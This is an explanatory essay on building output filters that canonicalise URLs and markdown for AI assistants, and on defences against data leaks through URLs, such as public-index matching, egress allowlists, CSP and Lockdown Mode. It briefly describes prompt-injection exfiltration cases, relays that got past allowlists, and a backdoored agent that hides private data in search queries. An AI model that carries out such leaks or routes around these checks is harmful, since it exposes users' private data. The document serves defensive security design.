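*Secure Input Handling* (Poll, 2024) also recommends canonicalising before any security decision, but warns that canonicalising hostile input can itself be dangerous. For example, spam filters and virus scanners unpack compressed files to inspect them, and one 42-kilobyte zip file expands to 4.3 gigabytes. Poll suggests doing a minimal check first, or limiting the memory and time the program may use. A chat product can similarly limit the length and nesting depth of an answer.

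Canonicalising should also have no effects outside the program. For example, a filter for web addresses should not expand a shortened link by requesting it. In *Curing the Vulnerable Parser* (2017), Bratus, Hermerschmidt and colleagues criticise the data format XML because a document can make the parser fetch another file and insert it before anything has validated the document. They counted 850 published vulnerabilities related to XML, 216 of which involved such external files, compared with 96 in total for JSON, a simpler format. These counts don't account for how much programmers use each format.

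The fourth step follows the programming rule "Parse, don't validate", which Poll quotes. A validating function takes a string and returns yes or no, so the rest of the program still has only the string and must parse it again. A parsing function returns the address's parts in a dedicated data type. If the fetching function accepts only that type, the compiler in many languages will report any code that passes it an unchecked string.

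Poll illustrates the danger of the first approach with the Windows code that the Blaster worm exploited in 2003. The code called a function to check that an address was valid, then used a separate loop to copy everything up to the first slash. The loop stopped only at a slash, so an address without one made it write past the end of its memory buffer.

Products sometimes check a rewritten copy of the text but pass on the original. mod_auth_openidc, an Apache login module, interpreted backslashes differently from browsers. In the code that Sonar reproduces, the fix replaces the backslashes only in the copy of the address that it checks, so the browser still receives the original. The March 2026 fix in vLLM also passes the rewritten address to its HTTP clients.

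### Two conditions

Let *F* stand for the first three steps, so that *F*(*s*) is the canonical value *v* that the filter obtains from the text *s*. Let *W* be the function that writes a value as text. The whole rewriting operation is then

*N*(*s*) = *W*(*F*(*s*)).

The first condition is that canonicalising twice gives the same result as canonicalising once:

*N*(*N*(*s*)) = *N*(*s*).

A filter is idempotent if running it twice gives the same result as running it once. A filter that deletes forbidden text can easily lack this property. If the forbidden text is `ab`, deleting it from `aabb` leaves `ab`, which the filter would delete on a second pass. Poll cites a flaw of this kind from 2005, in which deleting forbidden sequences from a file path could create new ones.

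Percent-decoding isn't idempotent either. The text `%2541` decodes to `%41`, which decodes to `A`. If one part of a product checks the text after one decoding and another part decodes it again, the second part uses unchecked text. In 2015 a doubly encoded web address crashed Chrome, apparently because code inside the browser decoded it twice and produced a null character.

The URL standard that browsers follow is meant to make parsing and serialising idempotent, so that repeating the two steps on their own output does not change it. When a contributor raised a conflict with this goal in 2023, van Kesteren replied that he wanted to keep idempotence because implementations without it had had "quite a few security issues".

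The second condition concerns the consumer, the program that acts on the text. It must recover the approved value from the written form:

*C*(*W*(*v*)) = *v*.

The equality *C*(*W*(*v*)) = *v* has to hold for every value *v* that the policy can approve. If it does, the filter's approval also applies to the value the consumer acts on. The filter has established that *P*(*v*) is true, and the consumer acts on *C*(*W*(*v*)), so *P*(*C*(*W*(*v*))) is also true. It doesn't matter how the consumer would have read the model's original text *s*, because the consumer never receives it.

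The first condition doesn't imply the second, because the consumer *C* does not appear in it. A function that returns every text unchanged is perfectly idempotent and gives no protection at all. A less trivial example is a filter that reads the numbers in an IP address as decimal and writes each with three digits:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The filter's value *v* | 192.0.2.10 |
| The written form *W*(*v*) | `192.000.002.010` |
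| The filter reads the written form again | 192.0.2.10 |
| A client that treats leading zeros as octal reads it | 192.0.2.8 |

The filter gets the same text however many times it repeats its work, but the client still contacts a different machine. The WHATWG standard avoids this by writing every number in an address in its shortest decimal form, here `192.0.2.10`, which both programs read the same way. A similar failure occurs in mutation XSS, where a sanitiser may read its own output correctly while the browser builds a different tree from it.

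The second condition doesn't imply the first in general, since the consumer might read the written form correctly while the filter's own parser misreads it. But if the filter and the consumer have the same parser, so that *F* = *C*, the first condition follows:

*N*(*N*(*s*)) = *W*(*F*(*W*(*v*))) = *W*(*v*) = *N*(*s*).

Writing a URL can also fail on the percent sign. Suppose a user asks the assistant to search a website for the literal text `%20`, which is the code for a space. If the writer copies the text unchanged into the query, the website decodes it and searches for a space. The writer has to encode the percent sign, which gives `%2520`. WHATWG's standard defines several sets of characters to encode. According to the standard, only two of them include the percent sign and therefore give "roundtripable data". The standard's own URL parser uses the others, because the URLs it reads may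 already contain encoded characters. A developer who builds a URL from separate values needs one of the two.

A canonical form should merge only spellings that are equivalent. WHATWG treats `example.com` and `example.com.`, with a final full stop, as different domains, so a filter that removes the full stop changes the domain.

### One answer from start to finish

Suppose the travel assistant gives this answer:

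```
The ferry [timetable][ferry] is online.

![The lighthouse](https://images.example:443/coast/lighthouse.png)

[ferry]: https://Example.co/ferry
```

It also calls its fetching tool with `HTTPS://example.co/lighthouse/hours#today` to get the lighthouse's opening hours. The product allows images from `images.example` and allows links and fetches to `example.co`. All three addresses are harmless and valid, but none is in canonical form.

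This pseudocode applies the procedure to them:

```
def read_address(text, purpose):
    parts, errors = parse_url(text)
    if errors or parts.userinfo:
        return None
    value = canonical(parts, purpose)
    return value if policy(value, purpose) else None

def prepare_answer(text):
    tree = parse_markdown(text)
    for node in tree.deepest_first():
        if node.type in ("link", "image"):
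            node.address = read_address(node.address, node.type)
            if node.address is None:
                node.replace_with_text()
        elif node.type not in PERMITTED_TYPES:
            node.replace_with_text()
    return write_html(tree)

def prepare_fetch(text):
    value = read_address(text, "fetch")
    if value is None:
        raise Refused
    return write_address(value)
```

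The markdown parser first resolves the reference-style link, whose address stands in a separate definition:

```
document
├─ paragraph
│  ├─ text "The ferry "
│  ├─ link, address "https://Example.co/ferry"
│  │  └─ text "timetable"
│  └─ text " is online."
└─ paragraph
   └─ image, address "https://images.example:443/coast/lighthouse.png"
      └─ text "The lighthouse"
```

The three addresses then go through `read_address` and `write_address`:

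| Step | Link | Image | Fetched address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse | `https`, `Example.co`, `/ferry` | `https`, `images.example`, `443`, `/coast/lighthouse.png` | `HTTPS`, `example.co`, `/lighthouse/hours`, `today` |
| Look for ambiguity | None | None | None |
| Canonicalise | `https`, `example.co`, `/ferry` | `https`, `images.example`, `/coast/lighthouse.png` | `https`, `example.co`, `/lighthouse/hours` |
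| Apply the policy | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Write | `https://example.co/ferry` | `https://images.example/coast/lighthouse.png` | `https://example.co/lighthouse/hours` |

Canonicalising changes the scheme and host to lowercase and removes port 443, the default for HTTPS. It also removes the fragment `today` from the fetched address because an HTTP client doesn't send it. It would keep the fragment in a link, since the fragment tells the browser where on the page to scroll. Many URL libraries canonicalise the scheme, host and port while parsing, so these steps may be a single function call.

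The function `write_html` produces the text for the browser:

```
<p>The ferry <a href="https://example.co/ferry">timetable</a> is online.</p>
<p><img src="https://images.example/coast/lighthouse.png" alt="The lighthouse"></p>
```

The definition of `ferry` has disappeared, and no later program has to resolve it. If the model had written raw HTML, `replace_with_text` would have turned it into visible text, with its angle brackets encoded.

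The image's address now sits inside HTML, so the browser has to undo two kinds of writing. Let *W*ᵤ write an address and *W*ₕ write HTML, and let *C*ᵤ and *C*ₕ be the browser's parsers for each. The browser obtains

*C*ᵤ(*C*ₕ(*W*ₕ(*W*ᵤ(*v*)))) = *C*ᵤ(*W*ᵤ(*v*)) = *v*,

provided that the condition holds for HTML and for addresses separately. For example, the query `width=600&height=400` contains an ampersand, which the HTML writer encodes as `&amp;`. The browser's HTML parser restores the ampersand before its URL parser starts. Each program that reads the text has to decode exactly one layer, in the reverse order of writing.

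The product should write separate output for each consumer. If the same answer also goes to a messaging app, the filter should write it from the tree in that app's notation instead of converting the HTML. Poll makes a similar point about names that a program puts into both database queries and web pages, since the two need different encodings. PHP once had a feature called magic quotes that automatically escaped all input on the assumption that it would end up in a database. PHP's developers removed it in 2012 after concluding that no one form of escaping suits every use.

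The product applies `prepare_answer` to each prefix of a streamed answer before displaying it. For the fetched address, the guard still has to check the IP addresses that the host name resolves to.

### Language-theoretic security

The procedure draws on language-theoretic security, or LangSec. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues summarise it in three requirements: a grammar should define the input a program accepts, the grammar should be as simple as possible, and a dedicated parser should validate the whole input before the program uses any of it. They use the term "shotgun parsing" for the opposite habit of scattering checks through the code in the hope that one of them will catch each bad input.

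An early application was Dejector, a 2005 tool to prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker's text changes the structure of a database query. According to a 2011 report by Sassaman and colleagues, a developer gives Dejector a set of known good queries, and Dejector removes every rule those queries don't need from the database's grammar and generates a parser from what is left. A query with any other structure fails to parse. Dejector took its grammar directly from the database program PostgreSQL, whereas several similar tools used a general SQL grammar and so risked parsing a query differently from the database they protected.

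Other researchers approximated the permitted queries with regular expressions. One group argued that this lost no precision in practice, because programs didn't build the kind of nested text that regular expressions can't describe. Sassaman and colleagues found four places where PostgreSQL's grammar allowed such nesting. An output filter that searches markdown with regular expressions makes a similar assumption about nesting.

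The 2017 article by Bratus and colleagues turns the approach into three design patterns that together cover most of the procedure:

| Pattern | What it does | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizer | Parses the whole input and passes on an object only if the input fits the grammar | 1 and 2 |
| Most Restrictive Input Definition | Limits the grammar to what the program needs | 2 |
| Unparser | Writes output from objects and encodes special characters as the output's grammar requires | 5 and 6 |

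The researchers explain that a recogniser for the input can't prevent injection into the output, because it doesn't include the output language's grammar. Similarly, a check on markdown can't guarantee that the resulting HTML is safe. When the input and output have the same grammar, the three patterns form a filter that can sit between two existing programs. The researchers' filter for DNP3, a protocol for industrial control systems, parses every message and writes it out again.

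Momot and colleagues tested how much the approach might prevent by reviewing 47 vulnerabilities in the encryption library OpenSSL, reported between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimate that a design free of the errors in their classification would have avoided 35 of them, or 74.5%. They attribute 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input instead of rejecting it. The researchers judged the causes themselves, after the fact, and the proportion could be quite different for a chat product because OpenSSL reads binary formats with many length fields. Still, the result suggests that careful programmers often get parsing wrong, even in security software.

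Markdown needs some adaptation because it has no invalid documents, so a parser for full markdown would never reject anything. The developer has to define a smaller language first. In the pseudocode, `PERMITTED_TYPES` does this by listing the kinds of node that the product needs. Addresses can have an even narrower definition. If the product's pictures all have simple names, every image address must match this regular expression from beginning to end:

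```
https://images\.example/[a-z]+/[a-z]+\.png
```

Regular expressions work well here because the pattern describes one complete address with no nesting. It excludes userinfo, backslashes, unusual ports and encoded characters, so there are very few ways for URL parsers to interpret a matching address differently.

### Strict grammars and tolerant browsers

Early internet programmers followed a different rule, Postel's principle, which told them to be conservative in what they sent and liberal in what they accepted. *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) argues that people have misread it as a reason to accept ambiguous messages and silently repair errors. An early version of the principle told programs to tolerate errors only "where the meaning is still clear". Whether a damaged message is clear depends on which other messages it could be confused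 with, so clarity is a property of the whole protocol. The paper's replacement rule begins "Be definite about what you accept".

WHATWG's tolerant URL standard is definite in another way, since it allows only one correct reading of any address, even a malformed one. These examples come from the standard's table of hosts before and after parsing. Its second column applies to web addresses, and its third applies to schemes that the standard doesn't treat specially.

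| Host as written | In a web address | Under other schemes |
|---|---|---|
| `EXAMPLE.COM` | `example.com` | `EXAMPLE.COM` |
| `faß.example` | `xn--fa-hia.example` | `fa%C3%9F.example` |
| `0xffffffff` | `255.255.255.255` | `0xffffffff` |
| `[0:0::1]` | `[::1]` | `[::1]` |
| `09` | Error | `09` |

If every program followed this standard, its tolerance would cause few differentials. The LangSec argument is stronger in practice because many HTTP clients follow other rules, and a complicated algorithm is harder to implement identically than a small grammar. Browsers can't adopt a strict grammar without breaking existing pages, but a product's filter doesn't need to support those pages, since it only handles what one model writes.

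A filter can combine the two approaches by parsing with a WHATWG library and rejecting any address that produces a validation error. It then parses valid addresses as browsers do and rejects most of the strange ones. The WHATWG standard encourages programs to report these errors but doesn't require it, so the developer needs a library that exposes them.

Rejecting malformed input is still useful when the filter rewrites addresses, because the consumer may not always recover *v* from *W*(*v*). If it did, a malformed address would do no harm. The filter might misjudge the intended host, but the policy would still test the host that the consumer will contact. Malformed input tends to produce unusual values, such as a path that contains an encoded backslash, which a writer or consumer is most likely to mishandle. Rejecting it leaves fewer values for which the second condition has to hold.

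Strict rules can reject legitimate text. Poll mentions the Dutch town of 's-Hertogenbosch and the company O'Reilly & Sons, whose names contain characters that are special in SQL or HTML. A form that rejected these characters would refuse real customers. An output filter should therefore encode special characters in prose and apply its strict rules only to addresses and markup. Some harmless addresses will still fail, especially if the model copied them from a carelessly written page. When one does, the filter can keep a link's text and remove its address, or return an error for a fetch so that the model can retry with a plainer spelling.

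Silent correction is riskier than either response. Poll gives the example of a program that changes April 31 to May 1, which may not be the date the user wanted. Bratus and colleagues cite Internet Explorer 8's protection against cross-site scripting, which used regular expressions to find and alter suspicious text in web pages, and made some harmless pages vulnerable. This filter patched the text in place, whereas the procedure rewrites all of it from a parsed value.

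### Addresses that must not change

Some web addresses contain a cryptographic signature that the server computed from the address's exact spelling. GitHub's image proxy uses signed addresses, and file storage services often use them for temporary download links. If the filter changes an encoded character or reorders the query parameters, the signature may no longer match, in which case the server will refuse the request.

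URL libraries normalise URLs in different ways. Kallus and Smith note that RFC 3986 leaves each parser to decide when to percent-encode a character, while the WHATWG standard specifies when to do so. They also found widespread differences in how parsers normalise capital letters, Unicode and the parts of a path.

A product with a policy about hosts can avoid most of this by rewriting only the scheme, host and port. It checks that the path and query contain only permitted characters and begin where the grammar requires, then copies them unchanged. The consumer then has to recover the host correctly, but the filter doesn't need to handle every encoding in the query.

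Another option is to accept an address only if it is already in canonical form:

*W*(*F*(*s*)) = *s*.

The filter then never changes an address, so it can't break a signature. It will reject some valid addresses, including all three in the travel assistant's output. These rejections are easier to accept for a fetching tool, where the model can try again, than for links in a finished answer.

The second condition applies to both options. The consumer must read the approved text as the same value the filter did, whether or not the filter rewrote it.

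### Programs in different languages

The simplest way to satisfy the second condition is to have the filter and the consumer share a parser. Momot and colleagues cite the Android Master Key flaws, in which a Java program verified an app's signature and a C++ program installed the app. The two programs read the same package differently, so an attacker could have one set of files verified and another installed. The eventual fix included using the same parser for both steps.

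A product that filters answers on a server and displays them in a browser often can't use the same parser for both steps, but reducing output to one agreed form doesn't require a shared parser. The two parsers only have to give the same result for the plain text that the filter writes, not for everything a model might produce.

The filter can also pass on the parsed value instead of text, which avoids the second parse. With prepared statements, a database parses the query with placeholders for the user's data, then inserts the data into the parsed query, where it can't change the structure. A fetching tool can give its HTTP client the host, port and path as separate values, if the client accepts them. A web page can create a link element and set its address directly, although the browser will still parse the address.

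Some projects make their parser available to other programs. The curl project added a URL interface to its library libcurl in 2018, largely in response to Tsai's research on URL parsers. According to daniel.haxx.se, an application that downloads files with libcurl can use this interface to parse URLs exactly as libcurl does. The same installed copy of libcurl should handle both parsing and downloading, since two versions may contain different fixes.

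Updates remain a problem even for a shared grammar. Dejector was tied to one revision of PostgreSQL's parser, so a database update could make its copy of the grammar obsolete. Browsers and WHATWG's standard also keep changing. A product that satisfies both conditions at release may fail them after someone else updates a library.

### Differential testing before a release

Differential testing runs the same input through two programs and compares the results. Researchers use it to discover new disagreements, but a product team can also use it as a release check, with cases that others have already published and fixed. The test should follow the path that the product really uses:

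```
for case in published_cases:
    value = filter_read(case.text)

    if value is None:
        assert case.may_be_rejected
        continue

    written = filter_write(value)
    assert filter_write(filter_read(written)) == written

    for consumer in production_consumers:
        assert relevant(consumer.read(written)) == relevant(value)
```

The second assertion tests the first condition, that canonicalising a second time changes nothing. The last tests whether each consumer recovers the approved value. The function `relevant`, which corresponds to π in the earlier notation, selects the parts that the policy depends on, such as the host. Without it, the test would fail over harmless differences, such as when one library represents an empty path as a slash.

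Without the assertion about rejection, a filter that refused every address would satisfy both conditions and pass, even though it would be useless. The collection therefore needs ordinary links and images that the filter must accept, as well as awkward ones that it may refuse.

Several published collections and fixed flaws can supply the cases:

| Source | What to compare |
|---|---|
| CommonMark's examples | The links and images found by the filter and the renderer |
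| The public URL tests that WHATWG links to | The host read by the filter and by each browser or client |
| The 2021 flaw in mod_auth_openidc | The host after rewriting |
| The two backslash flaws in vLLM | The host read by each HTTP client |
| OpenClaw's flaw with IPv4-mapped addresses | The IPv4 address that the guard obtains and the one the client connects to |
| Fixed sanitiser bypasses | The tree that the sanitiser wrote and the one the browser builds |

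Tests have to use the same versions and settings of the consuming programs that the product will ship with. Calling a client's URL parser separately may give the wrong answer if the client changes the address before parsing it. It is more reliable to replace the client's connection function with one that records the host and port. The test then covers the whole client without sending anything over the network. Browser tests can run on a closed network with a server that logs requests.

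Such testing can take little work. Sonar's test for mod_auth_openidc put random bytes between a permitted and a forbidden domain, and its log shows a result after just over 1,100 inputs. Trying every pair of bytes, with the domains in both orders, would take 2 × 256² = 131,072 inputs, which is still a small job for a computer. Sonar compared how the two parsers read the original text. A product that rewrites addresses should instead compare the filter's value with the consumer's reading of the new text, since a disagreement over discarded text can't affect the request.

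The team should run the check whenever its own code changes or any parser, client or renderer changes version. Browser updates can reach users before the team has tested them, so running the check regularly against pre-release versions can give some warning. If a case fails, the team can delay the update, fix the writer, or make the filter reject that kind of input until both programs parse it the same way again.

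Passing these tests doesn't prove that the second condition holds for every value. Even where it is possible to prove that two grammars describe the same language, the proof wouldn't show that the programs implement the grammars correctly or build the same trees. Tests give stronger evidence when the written form is narrowly defined, because they can cover a much larger share of a small language. For the lighthouse's address, they would need to try little more than lowercase letters, slashes and full stops.

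## Defences that hold when the filter misreads an address

Release tests cover only the disagreements that somebody has thought of, so a product also needs defences that work when its filter misreads an address. The consumer can apply the policy to its own parse of the address, which tests *P*(*C*(*s*)) instead of *P*(*F*(*s*)). The product can also limit what a request can contain or where it can go, so that a misread address does little harm.

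### Probabilistic and deterministic defences

Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, divides defences into probabilistic and deterministic ones. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances. A deterministic defence is a design choice that guarantees a particular attack will fail, whatever the model writes. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences but notes that nobody yet knows how to detect prompt injection deterministically. It therefore advises developers to expect some attacks to succeed.

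A model's resistance to planted instructions is probabilistic and can depend heavily on the wording of its rules. *The Framing Gap* (2026) studied agents that held a confidential value and also read untrusted text. A rule against disclosing the value "in any form" cut the leak rate from 31.9% to 0%. With a rule that named specific behaviours but omitted that phrase, the rate was 48.8%.

Newer models do much better in some tests. Willison discusses an evaluation by Anthropic in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against its models in Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent act without asking the user to approve each step. If every attack has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of

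*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is about 0.4% for 720 attempts. The limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and a real attacker can look for others. Willison wants independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could stop a malicious software package that the agent installs as part of its job.

A deterministic defence can also fail if it depends on reading the text correctly, as Copilot's link redaction did in EchoLeak. The defences below are useful mainly because they need less parsing or leave the parsing to the program that makes the request.

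### Safe Url and the public web

Safe Url, OpenAI's check on addresses that ChatGPT is about to request, does not ask whether a site is trustworthy. It asks whether the exact address is already public. OpenAI describes the procedure as follows:

1. A crawler with no access to users' conversations scans public pages and records the addresses it finds, much as a search engine does.
2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, the product looks for that address in the crawler's index.
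3. If the address is there, the agent loads it.
4. If not, the product tells the agent to try another website, or warns the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation.

Suppose the index contains `https://images.example/coast/lighthouse.png`. The travel assistant can load that picture even if no one has approved its host. If planted instructions make the model add the user's email address to the URL's query string, the crawler will never have recorded the resulting URL, so the assistant does not load it automatically. A list of trusted domains would treat both URLs the same way.

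The rule also solves most of the problems redirects cause. A recorded address may still redirect to an unknown host, but the address contains only public text, so the redirecting server can't pass on any private text from it.

Exact matching holds up well against parser differentials. The product loads an address automatically only if its exact text is in a set of recorded addresses. If the checking code and the HTTP client disagree about the host, the client may contact an unexpected machine. But the text of the address was on the public web independently of the conversation, so it is unlikely to contain the user's data under either reading.

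This reasoning holds only if the client requests the same string that the product looked up. OpenAI's announcement does not explain how the check treats equivalent spellings, such as an address with and without the default port. If a check ignores such differences, the client should request the spelling in the index and discard the model's, for the same reason that a rewriting filter discards the original text.

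The product must also find an address before it can check it. This is easy for a fetching tool, which receives the address as a separate argument. For an image in an answer, a check that relies on a markdown filter will miss any address the filter misses, so it is safer to run the check in the code that loads the image. A fetching tool still needs its guard against SSRF, since the host name in a public address can resolve to a machine on a private network.

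OpenAI promises only that the agent will not quietly leak user-specific data through the URL itself. The page may still be misleading or contain hostile instructions. Leaks through the URL are unlikely but still possible, because people sometimes post private links on public pages, where a crawler can record them.

In its paper on the mechanism, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, OpenAI acknowledges that a model can still reveal small amounts of information through its choice among public addresses, according to Johann Rehberger's review on Embrace The Red. To make this harder, Rehberger suggests caching each response for a few minutes or refusing to load the same address twice in one session. He considers the check a significant improvement but not a complete solution. As he understands it, once a user types an address, ChatGPT accepts it for the rest of that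 chat, which is reasonable because the user chose it.

His other concern is adoption, because a developer who adds a feature to an OpenAI product has to know that the check exists and call it. OpenAI's earlier check was missing from some apps. In March 2026 OpenAI said that Safe Url covered page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, a feature that compiles long reports from the web. Programs that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor, and third-party ChatGPT apps, run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks for the user's consent.

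OpenAI's announcement gives no measurements, such as how many harmless addresses fail the check or how often users accept the warning. *The Framing Gap* reports a small outside test in which the ChatGPT product leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, although the model accessed directly through OpenAI's API leaked in up to 100% of trials. By the formula above, zero leaks in 48 trials is compatible with a leak rate of up to about 6%. The researchers could not see inside the product and do not attribute the result to any mechanism. Safe Url may not have been involved, since OpenAI reports that training makes the model refuse in most of the attacks the company knows about.

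### Addresses already in the conversation

Anthropic has a similar rule for Claude's page-fetching tool, but the tool checks an address against the conversation instead of a public index. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* lists the permitted sources as the user's messages, the results of the developer's own tools, and earlier searches and fetches. Claude can't fetch an address it composed itself. The tool also rejects any address longer than 250 characters, and a developer can limit the number of fetches, which is unlimited by default.

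This approach needs no crawler and works for a page that went online a minute ago, but an untrusted page can introduce addresses into the conversation. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, credits Ayush Paul with finding the resulting gap, which allowed the `web_fetch` leak that Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic's newer documentation also describes a setting that excludes addresses found only in the results of the developer's tools.

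Both companies' rules depend on where an address came from, so they work without extracting the host correctly. Anthropic's optional domain list still relies on correct extraction. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* page warns that URL parsers may normalise Unicode differently, and recommends listing domains in basic Latin characters where possible.

Anthropic acknowledges a residual risk and advises against using the tool where Claude handles sensitive data alongside untrusted input. The advice is sound, but it rules out many tasks people want a web-connected assistant to do, such as using a website to help answer an email.

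### Blocking outside images

A chat product can prevent data leaks through image URLs by not rendering images from other hosts, as Google does in Gemini. The rule works best in the renderer, which can show an image's description instead, whichever markdown syntax the model used. The product must also stop raw HTML from creating images.

The drawback is that the user sees no photograph of the lighthouse unless the product has its own copy. The product must have that copy before the model writes its answer, because if the product's server downloads the picture on request, the server sends the address to the outsider, just as the browser would have.

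A rule that restricts image loading does not restrict other requests. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a since-fixed flaw that let Gemini's browsing tool leak a user's location and saved information, because Google's defences against image leaks did not apply to the tool. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* makes a similar distinction for Reprompt, a 2026 flaw in Copilot that relied on Copilot's own outgoing requests rather than images.

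### A strict image policy in the browser

A Content Security Policy can enforce the same kind of rule in the browser. For the travel assistant, the server could send this header with the page:

```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self'; img-src https://images.example
```

The first rule limits scripts, fonts and most other non-image resources to the site that served the page. The second permits images only from `images.example`. Because the browser checks the host it is about to contact, it would still block an image whose host a server-side filter had misread.

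After Rehberger reported that Bing Chat could leak data through images, Microsoft added a content security policy (CSP) in May 2023 that generally prevented images from loading. Microsoft 365 Copilot's looser policy did not stop EchoLeak, because attackers could use one of the permitted hosts as a relay.

The main difficulty in adopting a Content Security Policy is finding out what the page already loads. A large product may get logos, profile pictures and charts from several hosts, and a policy that omits one will break part of the page. The server can first send the policy in report-only mode, in which the browser reports violations without blocking anything. The developers can then add the missing hosts, or move the files to a listed host, before they turn on blocking.

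### Egress allowlists

A CSP does not cover a coding agent that runs commands on a developer's computer. Each command may start other programs with their own URL parsers, and a program can build an address that never appears in the model's output. An egress allowlist, which limits outgoing connections to approved hosts, therefore has to work at the network level.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes such a system for Claude Code. The operating system confines the agent's commands to a sandbox, and their only route to the internet is a proxy outside it. A connection takes place in this order:

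1. A program in the sandbox asks the proxy to connect it to a host.
2. The proxy compares the host with the approved domains.
3. If the host is approved, the proxy opens the connection.
4. If it is not, the user can refuse, allow it once, or add it to the list.

The restrictions also cover any scripts and programs that a command starts. A setting lets an organisation limit agents to domains its administrators have approved.

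For an encrypted connection, a program normally gives the proxy a host and port, not a full URL. The program has already extracted the host from the URL, and the proxy connects to the same host it checked, so an earlier filter's reading of the address doesn't matter. The proxy still has to compare the host with the list correctly, which includes matching the right-hand end of a domain and recognising unusual spellings of an IP address.

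Restricting where requests can go also helps when a request looks normal. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a model in which an attacker has built a hidden behaviour. The model encodes private details and sends them in what looks like an ordinary search query. A filter that looks for names or email addresses could easily miss them, but an egress allowlist would block the request unless the attacker's server was on it.

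Anthropic's proxy does not otherwise inspect the traffic, so it cannot prevent a leak to a permitted host. In January 2026 Willison reported that PromptArmor had used this gap in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to upload files to an attacker's account on a service that the default list permitted. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a domain allowlist and a separate setting that limits the HTTP methods. Restricting the methods can prevent ordinary uploads, but a request for a page can still carry data in its address.

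### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has a stricter option that turns off most of ChatGPT's connections to the outside. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on February 13 for business, education and healthcare customers. On June 4 OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page, the setting makes these changes:

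- Web browsing uses only cached pages, so results may be old or missing.
- ChatGPT may not show images in its answers or retrieve them from the web, though users can still upload and generate images.
- Deep Research and agent mode are off.
- Programs written in Canvas cannot use the network, and ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis.
- On personal accounts, connected apps lose live access and the ability to make changes where these conflict with the setting.

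Cached browsing depends very little on correct parsing. ChatGPT uses the address only to find a page in OpenAI's cache, and no live request leaves the company's network. If the software misreads the address, the user gets the wrong page or none. Safe Url still contacts the website when an address is public, so the choice of addresses can leak data. Cached browsing should prevent that leak too, because a site's owner learns nothing when ChatGPT reads a page from the cache.

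Lockdown Mode leaves some routes open, and OpenAI does not guarantee that it prevents every leak. It does not affect Codex's network access, and a user can turn it off for a single chat. In workplaces with managed accounts, administrators decide which apps stay available, and OpenAI advises them not to enable actions that change data if an outsider could see the result. Instructions planted in a cached page or uploaded file can still make an answer wrong.

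Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approves of the design because its limits are deterministic and do not rely on an AI system that an attacker might also fool. He adds that the design's existence implies ChatGPT's default settings lack robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI has never claimed otherwise and describes Safe Url as one of several layers, but many users have probably never read that description.

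The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* argues that the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, acknowledges the tradeoff but considers it worthwhile for people at higher risk because of who they are or the data they handle.

### How the measures compare

| Measure | Example | What it stops | Main cost | What it assumes about parsing |
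|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a public index | ChatGPT | Automatic requests to newly composed addresses | A crawler, and warnings for unindexed pages | The client requests the string that the product looked up |
| Address already in the conversation | Claude's `web_fetch` | Requests to addresses the model composes | Some useful pages are out of reach | The same |
| No outside images | Gemini | Automatic image requests | No pictures from other sites | None about markdown if the renderer enforces it; otherwise the filter must find every image |
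| Strict image CSP | Bing Chat in 2023 | The browser's image requests to other hosts | An inventory of the page's resources | Only that the browser reads an address consistently |
| Egress allowlist | Claude Code's sandbox | Connections to unapproved hosts, from any program in the sandbox | Upkeep of the list and interrupted work | The proxy compares hosts correctly |
| Cached browsing | ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | Live requests to websites | Old or missing pages | Almost nothing |
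| User confirmation | Copilot in Outlook | Actions that the user recognises as wrong | Interruptions | The user sees the destination that the client will contact |

The first three measures restrict particular requests, so a product with several routes to the network needs them on every route. An egress allowlist covers more routes with a single rule, but only for software that runs inside the sandbox. A web product can't impose one on its users' browsers. The closest equivalent there is a CSP.

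### Warnings and strict lists

OpenAI objects to domain allowlists partly on usability grounds. People visit many sites beyond the popular ones, so a strict list produces frequent false alarms, which can train people to click through warnings without thinking.

If, hypothetically, a user sees 20 warnings a week and only one in 10,000 concerns a real leak, that warning will come, on average, after nearly ten years of false alarms. Few people would still be reading the warnings by then. A warning is more likely to work if the product shows it rarely, which means deciding most cases without asking the user.

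Stricter limits on an agent can reduce how often it interrupts the user. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that the sandbox made safe. This figure doesn't measure how many leaks the sandbox prevented.

What the user is asked to approve also matters. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user must approve the text and send it. Most people would read an email before sending it anyway, so this review is already part of the task. An unfamiliar web address is much harder to judge. A person can mistake userinfo for the host, just as a filter can, so a warning should separately show the host that the client will contact. Safe Url can also show the user the information that would be sent, which is easier to assess than a long query string.

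Strict checks can also cause problems for website owners. In *OpenAI's Aura Safety Check Can Block Your Site From ChatGPT Browsing*, Taylor (2026) advises owners to collect logs and test results and request a review if ChatGPT's agents cannot open their sites. A small business may not notice that its site is blocked until it loses customers who rely on an assistant.

The usability objection is strongest for general browsing, where no developer can list every useful site in advance. It is much weaker for images in a chat window. For example, a travel assistant that displays only its own photographs can restrict images to one host without showing users any warnings.
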